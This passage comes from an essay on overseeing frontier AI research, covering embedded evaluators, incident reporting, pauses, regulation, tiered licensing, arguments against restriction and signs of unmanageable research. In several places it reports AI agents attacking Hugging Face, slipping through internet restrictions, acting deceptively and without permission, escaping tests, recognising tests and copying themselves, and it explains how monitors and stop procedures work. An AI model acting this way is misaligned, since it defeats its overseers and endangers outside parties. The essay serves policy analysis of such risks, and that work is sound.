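Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He nonetheless prefers the arrangement to none, and would judge it by whether the number of evaluators grows as models become more capable. Still,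 evaluators at METR have already estimated how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, which outsiders could not have done.

### Incident reports

Companies can also learn from each other's accidents. Suppose a certain kind of escape happens once in 10,000 training runs. A company that does 2,000 runs has an 18% chance of seeing it. Five such companies that share their reports have a 63% chance of learning about it.

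OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training and testing, experiments to find the cause of serious misbehaviour, and publication of the findings once an investigation ends. They also call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published a week earlier, proposed common protocols for reporting incidents. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require public reports of serious incidents.

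A duty to report helps only if the developer notices the incident, which it can fail to do. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Reports also come after the harm, so they work much better for dangers that begin with small accidents than for an agent whose first serious failure is irreversible.

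### The power to suspend work

Someone has to be able to stop a project when evidence suggests it is unsafe. OpenAI paused its own work several times after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, while the company strengthened its research environments. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

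OpenAI also cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without asking permission.

Anthropic's delays came in November, and Amodei said that no incident had caused them.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
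|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | Work on less capable models |
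| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Plans to train new models from the same base |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next generation of models | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller internal research |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Safety work, with over 100 more staff moving to it |

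These pauses are far narrower than the six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Each one stopped a particular activity for a stated reason, which made it limited enough for a company to accept alone. However, narrow pauses may leave the overall pace almost unchanged. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing top models during the autumn, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in the same month that it announced its pause on releases.

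Supervisors also have to stop dangerous activity quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they are supposed to pause the activity. A dangerous agent could therefore have up to an hour before it is stopped, which may be enough to copy files out of a laboratory. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which is a substantial burden but a much smaller one than giving up the research.

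### What governments can order

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. But the act mainly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could force the month-long agent off sale much more easily than stop a laboratory from learning how to train one.

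Companies' compliance documents reflect this focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

In the United States, California and New York have disclosure laws, and Illinois has an audit law. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, but those procedures may be weak. There is no comparable federal law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic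 προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary commitments.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for stronger oversight on 21 September. Their statement, which Mark Brakel criticised a week later, appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

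The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration does not directly propose a slowdown. The declaration also does not specify what states should do once they have met. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The governments with authority over most frontier laboratories have therefore not endorsed even this declaration.

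### How to keep review from stalling useful work

A badly designed permit system could do nearly as much damage as a ban. If reviewers had to approve every experiment with an agent, thousands of harmless projects would wait behind the few dangerous ones. Supporters of oversight have several ways to avoid such delays.

Rules for supervising risky research can define their scope by hazard. A rule for "agents" would cover a program that books flights, while a rule for systems that can copy their own weights, escape containment or improve their successors would cover far fewer projects. Tiers can match the scrutiny to the danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading ones, starts with preliminary tests that take little effort and adds demanding ones only for models that come near a threshold.

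Deadlines stop reviewers from refusing a project by never answering. The rule should also cover what happens if reviewers miss the deadline. Silence could count as permission for low-risk work, but it should count as refusal for the most dangerous work, just as an unanswered alert pauses a training run under OpenAI's guidelines.

Anthropic already exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, Freedom Bunker reports. Exempting safety research seems sensible, but an exemption based on purpose could allow much of the work the rule is meant to restrict. For example, OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which would be safety research carried out through recursive self-improvement. Exempting activities that are harmless whatever their purpose, such as testing a finished model without changing it, would be safer.

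Applicants also need a way to appeal to people who did not make the original decision, since a reviewer who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful discoveries has a reason to refuse too often. Expiry dates would help remove rules that are no longer needed. A restriction could lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it with current evidence. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would similarly change as confidence in safety methods grew. Where the harm would be irreversible, though, supporters of a restriction should not have to keep proving that it is needed, so it would be better to require a review on a fixed date while the restriction stayed in force.

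### One proposal in three tiers

Suppose a laboratory wants to build an agent that improves model-training code so that each training run needs less computing power. The amount of supervision could depend on what the agent works on and how much it does alone.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the laboratory provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Rewrites training code for a tiny model on a sealed computer | A short description and a few cheap tests | None, since work starts at once |
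| Review | Works on code for medium-sized models, with an engineer approving each change | Full test results, records and a running total of the gains | 30 days |
| Licence | Works on the next frontier model and runs its own experiments | A safety case, an embedded evaluator and an automatic stop | 90 days |

Under a notification system, the laboratory submits a description of its project and begins the same day. It must contact the supervisor again if the agent finds an improvement that also works on larger models, because the same project then poses a different hazard.

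When the regulator reviews a laboratory's research, it considers the combined gains from all the projects. Suppose any project that makes training more than 10% more efficient needs a licence. The laboratory could divide its work into ten projects that each bring a 7% gain. None would reach the limit, but together they would nearly double efficiency, since 1.07<sup>10</sup> is about 1.97. The laboratory therefore has to keep a running total of the gains across all its projects.

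To get a licence, the laboratory would have to show that people could still catch harmful changes to the code. It could secretly plant 50 flaws and see how many its engineers found. Suppose they find 45, missing one in ten, and that one in 500 of the agent's own changes is harmful. The chance that at least one harmful change gets through is then about 18% over 1,000 changes and about 86% over 10,000. The regulator could therefore license 1,000 changes and require a new test before allowing more. The real risk may be higher than this estimate, because the agent might hide flaws better than the people who planted them for the test.

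The licence would also expire when the agent produced a successor. A more capable successor might write code that engineers could no longer follow, so the laboratory would need new evidence before letting it do the same job. Without that evidence, the regulator would refuse a new licence, and supervision would have led the laboratory to give up that one step.

The tiers spare harmless work most of the delay. If 80 of 100 proposals needed only notification, 17 needed review and three needed a licence, and reviewers always took the full time allowed, the average wait would be 7.8 days, compared with 90 days if every proposal had a 90-day wait. These figures are invented, and a real regulator would have to set the boundaries while much less certain about what each agent could do.

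### Companies as their own judges

Much of the oversight in 2026 was not independent, because companies wrote the rules, tested their own models against them and decided whether the models had passed.

A company can change a rule that it wrote for itself. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as its models were approaching the abilities the pledge covered. Its policy went from version 3.0 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) within five months. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a correction or an excuse.

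Measurement is also difficult. OpenAI wants to base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculated its published figures from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much better at the work that worries people.

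The judges mostly belong to the company as well. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar internal councils at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their outside evaluators. If a careful evaluator would approve a doubtful project 20% of the time, a company that quietly consulted five and published the most favourable opinion would get an approval 67% of the time. Anthropic has reduced this risk by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the choice of reviewers and ask for external reviews, but the trust is part of the company's governance.

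The pauses show that self-regulation sometimes changes what companies do. OpenAI gave up a release and says its training pause hurt it competitively. But both decisions are ambiguous evidence, because an agent that deceives its users is also a bad product. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancelled release part of the normal course of business. Anthropic's delay did not obviously hurt it much with investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Nobody has yet seen what these companies would do if a model were safe enough to sell, far ahead of its rivals and too dangerous to use for building the next one.

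The obvious remedy is to let a public authority decide. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the law could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused, which would give them a reason to do more than the rules require.

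Companies also try to influence the law. In October, safety campaigners objected that a leaked bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for early 2027. It could make safety tests easier to compare, but because the companies would run it, it would have the same conflict of interest as each company has alone.

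Some critics would not accept even a well-designed law of this kind. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. To satisfy him, supervisors would need the power to refuse a project permanently and the independence to use that power against the country's most valuable companies. American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects it to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may still resist.

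## The case against restricting research

Many people would let the laboratory train its month-long agent without asking anyone's permission, because they believe that stopping or delaying the research would do more harm than the research itself. The laboratory would still have to follow the laws that apply to every company, and pay for any damage.

Opponents of restrictions argue that a careful developer that stops gives its lead to a careless one, that delaying AI lets people die whom it could have saved, that enforcement requires dangerous power over researchers, and that defences against AI come from the same research as the dangers. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

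### Who opposed a slowdown in 2026

The most powerful opponent of restrictions is Donald Trump. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, and he and his allies dismiss safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

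In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, he also conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. Days earlier, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. So he objects to restraint at home but is willing to hold back AI development in a rival country.

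Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the industry, in September put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang accepts that safety matters but regards it as an engineering problem, and wants companies to answer for failures under existing law before anyone writes new rules for AI. He suspects that the AI companies calling for regulation really want relief from the laws they already face. Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He left Nvidia in November, but its board voted unanimously to reinstate him on the 23rd (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

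Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports that Huang also described recursive self-improvement as a mixture of existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data. He wanted people to distinguish laboratory research from products, which companies can test before anyone uses them. But existing techniques can combine into a process that moves too fast to check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test rather than a product.

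Nvidia would lose sales if companies trained fewer large models. That is a reason to examine Huang's arguments closely, but it does not refute them, and the companies he criticises have commercial interests too.

Some researchers also think people exaggerate the danger. In *What do we want from AI?*, Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, dismisses an AI takeover as unrealistic in the near to medium term. He expects AI mainly to help people do things "10% better", and thinks commercial and military pressure would defeat any long pause, though he favours regulation. He cites a survey of 4,000 AI researchers in which about half saw more benefits than risks and another 30% thought the two balanced. That is compatible with the 2023 survey in which many researchers saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome, because someone can expect AI to do good overall and still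 worry about disaster.

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, argues that stories of AI catastrophe depend on a long chain of doubtful steps. If a disaster required four independent steps, each with a 10% chance, its probability would be one in 10,000. But if each step had a 50% chance, the probability would be about 6%, and there may be other routes to disaster. Özkural also argues that slow experiments and manufacturing would prevent any single company from making a sudden leap. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This does not refute him, since a doubling is far from a runaway process, but it is a reason to be less confident than he was.

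### The proactionary principle

Max More, who had answered Joy in 2000, later developed a general rule for decisions about new technology, based on discussions at the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004. More was responding to the precautionary principle. One well-known version of that principle calls for protective measures against a threat even before scientists have established cause and effect, and requires those who want to go ahead to prove their case. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) instead places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction, because it treats the freedom to innovate as valuable to humanity.

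Its other rules include:

- Count the benefits that a restriction would lose as fully as the harm it would prevent.
- Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and treat natural risks such as disease on the same basis as technological risks.
- Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and keep the restriction in proportion.
- Give irreversible harm priority over temporary harm.
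- Set a time to reconsider the decision, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed.

These rules conflict when applied to the month-long agent. Cancer is a proven threat, while an agent's escape from human control is hypothetical, which favours the research. But extinction is irreversible and as severe as any harm could be, so someone who puts its chance at 10% could use the same principle to support a ban. The disagreement is then about whether a 10% guess is good enough evidence of a significant probability.

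The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, because the side that bears it loses. Cohen wants developers to show that a long-term planner is safe, while More would want Cohen to show that it is dangerous. More's rule has the advantage of letting people learn by trying things, which works well as long as they survive their mistakes.

How much proof people demand may depend on what they stand to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) gives the example of companies that profit from fossil fuels without bearing the full burden of the pollution. Similarly, a laboratory would collect the revenue from its agent, but outsiders could suffer much of the damage if the agent escaped.

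### Does stopping give the lead to someone careless?

The race argument is that a developer who stops only changes who builds the dangerous system. A simple game shows when this is true. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to stop or continue. A developer who continues alone gains a lead worth 4 units, and the one who stopped loses 6. If both continue, neither gains a lead. Each active project also creates a risk of disaster that lowers each developer's result by an average of 2 units. In each cell, A's result comes first.

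| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −8 | −4, −4 |

If B stops, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −4 by continuing and −8 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get −4, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop would not last unless someone enforced it.

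Now suppose the research is more dangerous, so that each active project costs both developers 5 units.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −11, −1 |
| **A continues** | −1, −11 | −10, −10 |

A joint stop is now stable, because a developer who broke the agreement would get −1 instead of 0. But a race is stable too, since developer A would still do worse by stopping alone. With these numbers, a developer should stop if it thinks the other is more likely than not to stop too. If each active project reduced both developers' payoffs by 8 units, each would do better to stop even if the other continued.

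In general, developers that stop together have no incentive to resume, even without enforcement, when the expected harm to each from its own project exceeds the value of taking the lead. Stopping alone makes sense only when that harm exceeds the loss from falling behind.

More's careless rival is a developer who believes the harm is small. If A expects each project to cause 8 units of harm and B expects it to cause none, A stops and B takes the lead. Better arguments might change B's mind. A law could change B's choice without changing its beliefs, if B expected the penalty to outweigh the benefit of leading.

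Trump's version of the argument assumes that China would keep up its pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and partly by buying training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

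The finding about release delays does little to support limits on research, because American companies would go on improving their models in private. The effect also depends on Chinese companies continuing to copy American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If those safeguards last, Chinese companies will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will do less to slow them.

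Huang's own view of the race also suggests that a country would lose less by stopping. Kiến Thức reports him saying that success depends partly on how well a country uses AI in its companies, schools and laboratories. If so, a research lead of a few months is worth less, and in the game a joint stop becomes easier to maintain.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would cost 60 million lives. The delay would also save lives on average if people used the year to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. It breaks even when it reduces that chance by

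60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0073, or about 0.7 percentage points.

A year's delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives on average, more than the delay would lose. Cutting it only to 9.5% would save 41 million, which is fewer than the delay would lose. To justify the delay, a year of safety work would have to remove about 7% of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and 73% for someone who puts it at 1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is below 0.7% should reject the delay, however good the safety work.

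This calculation counts deaths, not the years of life each person loses. Many of those who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill every child. Suppose AI would give each person it saved another 15 years, and extinction would cost the average person 40. The delay would then break even at less than 0.3 points. If AI could make old people young again, most of this difference would disappear.

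The calculation also leaves out future generations. If extinction prevented ten times as many future lives as there are people alive today, the break-even point would fall to about 0.07 points. It would fall to the same level if AI prevented only a tenth of each year's deaths. Doubt about the benefits is reasonable, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach patients. But AI might also prevent wars or pandemics and make life much better, in which case waiting would do more harm.

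In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. In his model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which means about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If AI only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

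Most people who want a delay do not want to wait forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In this model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

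| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Long waits make the most sense when the initial risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

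The results depend heavily on the death rate. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Many people alive today are young and will not die for decades, so the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Using the actual rate in the formula lengthens Bostrom's eight-month wait to almost 12 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the right wait could clearly be much longer than eight months.

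Earlier models also found that some risk could be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that people who cared mainly about their own survival would accept even more. Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones asks how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, and the acceptable risk is much greater if AI also lowers death rates.

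In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He says in the preface that choosing the best date would require other considerations, that he has set aside an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk, and that the paper does not by itself support any policy. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

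Even people now alive have conflicting interests, and whoever sets the launch date decides for all of them. Bostrom points out that someone old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch, while someone young and healthy can wait for a safer one.

### Power over researchers

A government that wants to stop a line of research has to find out who is doing it. Bostrom warns that the measures needed to enforce a pause could push society towards totalitarianism. Exempting national security could move AI work into the armed forces, where it would be less open and someone would be more likely to use it to seize power. A pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. More argues that a ban also takes away people's freedom to learn through experiment.

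Some kinds of pause take more power to enforce than others. Bostrom thinks a leading company that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions would avoid many of these dangers. That pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up, but the lead is currently only a few months. A worldwide ban could last much longer, but it would need the strongest enforcement and would leave no country where development could continue if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

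Özkural claims that "Banning AI research is essentially banning all computer research", because AI is the high point of computer science. He was arguing against a UN-controlled AI that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His claim is a good objection to banning everything called AI. Fisher counts search engines, digital cameras and route planning among the uses of AI, and few people would want research on those to require official approval.

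The claim is a much weaker objection to a narrow ban. A rule against agents that can copy their own weights would not affect most of computer science. Özkural himself argues that AI need not be an agent, and calls avoiding autonomy the "simplest solution" to harmful drives in AI. If he is right that useful AI does not require autonomy, a ban on fully autonomous agents would not end AI research, let alone computer science.

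The limit on training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also not affect most researchers. A chip that performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 32 years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a student with a few chips could not exceed it by accident.

Özkural's objection is stronger against the part of the draft that restricts ideas. A researcher trying to improve weather forecasts may find a faster way to coordinate distant computers, but the same method could make it easier to train a forbidden model outside monitored facilities. Officials would have to judge what others might do with the method. Scher and colleagues would therefore need to show either that officials could separate dangerous methods from ordinary computer science, or that a limit on computing power would still provide enough time without restrictions on ideas.

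Leaving research unrestricted can also concentrate power, since a company that built a superintelligence first might become more powerful than any inspector. Governments could enforce some limits by inspecting a small number of very large data centres, which is far less intrusive than inspecting everyone's home computers.

### Defences that come from the same research

Defending against dangerous AI may require advanced AI. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, calls it crucial that defenders of computer networks get the latest AI tools before hackers do. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and each use of a new tool finds 80% of those that remain. If defenders use the tool first, they can fix 80 flaws, and attackers will then find only 16. If attackers use it first, they can exploit 80. A ban that only careful companies obeyed could therefore leave everyone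 less safe.

This example supports giving defenders early access to a tool more than it supports unrestricted research. A government could ban self-improving agents but exempt work on finding and fixing security flaws. Defenders also cannot always respond in time. The same column notes that a germ created with AI would always have the "first-mover advantage", because it could spread before anyone had a way to stop it.

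Bostrom argues that until someone builds a system close to superintelligence, safety researchers can study only weaker ones. Once such a system exists, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress before the work slows. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards such a system and being ready to pause before full use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a ban would stop research just before safety work became most productive.

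The strategy assumes that a laboratory can hold the finished system safely while people study it. In Bostrom's models, the disaster can happen only at launch. But a thief could steal the system's weights before then, and the escapes of 2026 happened during tests.

One of his models also relies on safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. It starts by treating seven values for the true risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. A single pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%. If the system could recognise the test, as Cohen fears, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%. The laboratory would then have hurried to build a system that it could not trust or safely keep.

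## Whether unmanageable research can be recognised in advance

To give up dangerous research, people have to identify it before anyone does it. Research is unmanageable if neither careful design nor supervision could keep its dangers acceptably small. Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could make such judgements about whole technologies. Even people judging a single line of AI research would have very little evidence.

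### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products and use it on a large scale.

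Before the laboratory trains its agent for month-long tasks, nobody knows whether the agent would hide its goals. Five years later there might be plenty of evidence, but thousands of businesses could depend on such agents and every rival could know how to train them. Control at that stage would be expensive, and it would be useless if the harm were irreversible.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. All three assumptions are open to doubt for AI. A model can go from training to internal use within weeks, so there may be no long early stage. Some knowledge comes early; for example, Joy was writing about self-copying machines in 2000. And a company with close rivals may have little power to change course even at the beginning.

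To make technology easier to control, Collingridge advised people to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and choose designs that still work when something goes wrong. Genus and Stirling add that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they know little about the particular technology. For example, people can tell that a self-copying agent would be hard to get rid of even if they don't know what it would do.

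### Six questions about a research avenue

A reviewer can therefore look for features that would make any mistake hard to notice or correct, without predicting the mistake itself. Six questions cover the main ones:

1. Can people test the system safely? Michael Cohen and his co-authors base their proposed ban on this question, because an agent that recognises a test can pass it and still be dangerous.
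2. Can people recall the results if something goes wrong? Collingridge's preference for correctable technologies is the basis for this question.
3. Can people inspect what the system is doing? Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to consider this before they adopt a new kind of model.
4. Does the danger arise during the research? METR has warned that a model can be dangerous before its release.
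5. Is there a safer route to the same benefit? Collingridge wanted people to keep such alternatives open, and Scientist AI is an attempt to provide one.
6. Could the system itself be harmed? The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban on this ground.

The questions about testing, inspection and harm to the system come from published criteria for AI research. The questions about recall and safer routes apply Collingridge's general advice to AI. The question about timing turns METR's warning into a criterion. No published checklist combines all six questions, and nobody has tested how well the questions predict trouble.

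The answers cannot be added up into a score. People can accept a system they cannot recall if they can test it properly first. If the danger arises during the research, rules about release come too late. A safer way to reach the same goal leaves the original research just as dangerous, but people lose less by giving it up.

### Self-replicating agents: can anyone recall them?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, its application code and the software it needs to run.

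The owner of an ordinary faulty program can delete it, but an agent that copies itself may spread faster than people can find it. Suppose each copy makes one more copy a day, and defenders delete 40% of all the copies every evening. The number grows by 20% a day, so one copy becomes about 240 in a month. If the defenders delete 60% instead, the number shrinks by 20% a day, and 1,000 copies fall to about one in a month. To eliminate the agent in this example, the defenders must delete more than half the copies each day, and a larger share if it copies itself faster.

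*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that someone releases deliberately, as criminals already do with computer worms, and an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. Built-in limits might restrain the second kind, but a criminal releasing an agent would leave them out.

Researchers disagree about how close agents are to replicating on their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as speculative and conflicting. It examines two studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues found weak support for the ability, while Black and colleagues tested agents on the separate tasks that replication would require and found that the agents were not yet good enough. No agent in either study kept copying itself without help while also obtaining computing power and avoiding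 detection. Both studies are old for this field, so they are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Better tests are possible but risky. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down services to free up computing power, and researchers watch whether an agent responds by copying itself. If such an agent escaped from its test environment, as several did in 2026, the test could cause the harm it was meant to study.

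*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registration instead of a ban. Companies would set rules for copying in advance, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to approve each copy. A software lock would stop the original agent from relaying messages or transactions for an unregistered copy, and the rules could make the company liable for what the copy did. This could suit companies that want to run many copies of an agent openly. It would do little about a copy on a hijacked computer, which would not need the original agent to relay anything.

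People can recognise the danger of self-replication early, because it is inherent in copying, but it is harder to judge when agents will gain the ability. It may appear without anyone aiming for it, since an agent that is good at programming and running servers already has many of the skills it would need. A ban on building agents designed to copy themselves would prevent little useful research, but it would not stop the ability from arising as a by-product of other work.

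### Reasoning that people cannot read

Leading AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second program can read this text and raise an alarm if a model seems to be planning something harmful. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain why the text is often informative. A standard model passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return a result to the bottom for more work only by writing it down. It therefore cannot do a long piece of reasoning without writing. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning, but it does not have to.

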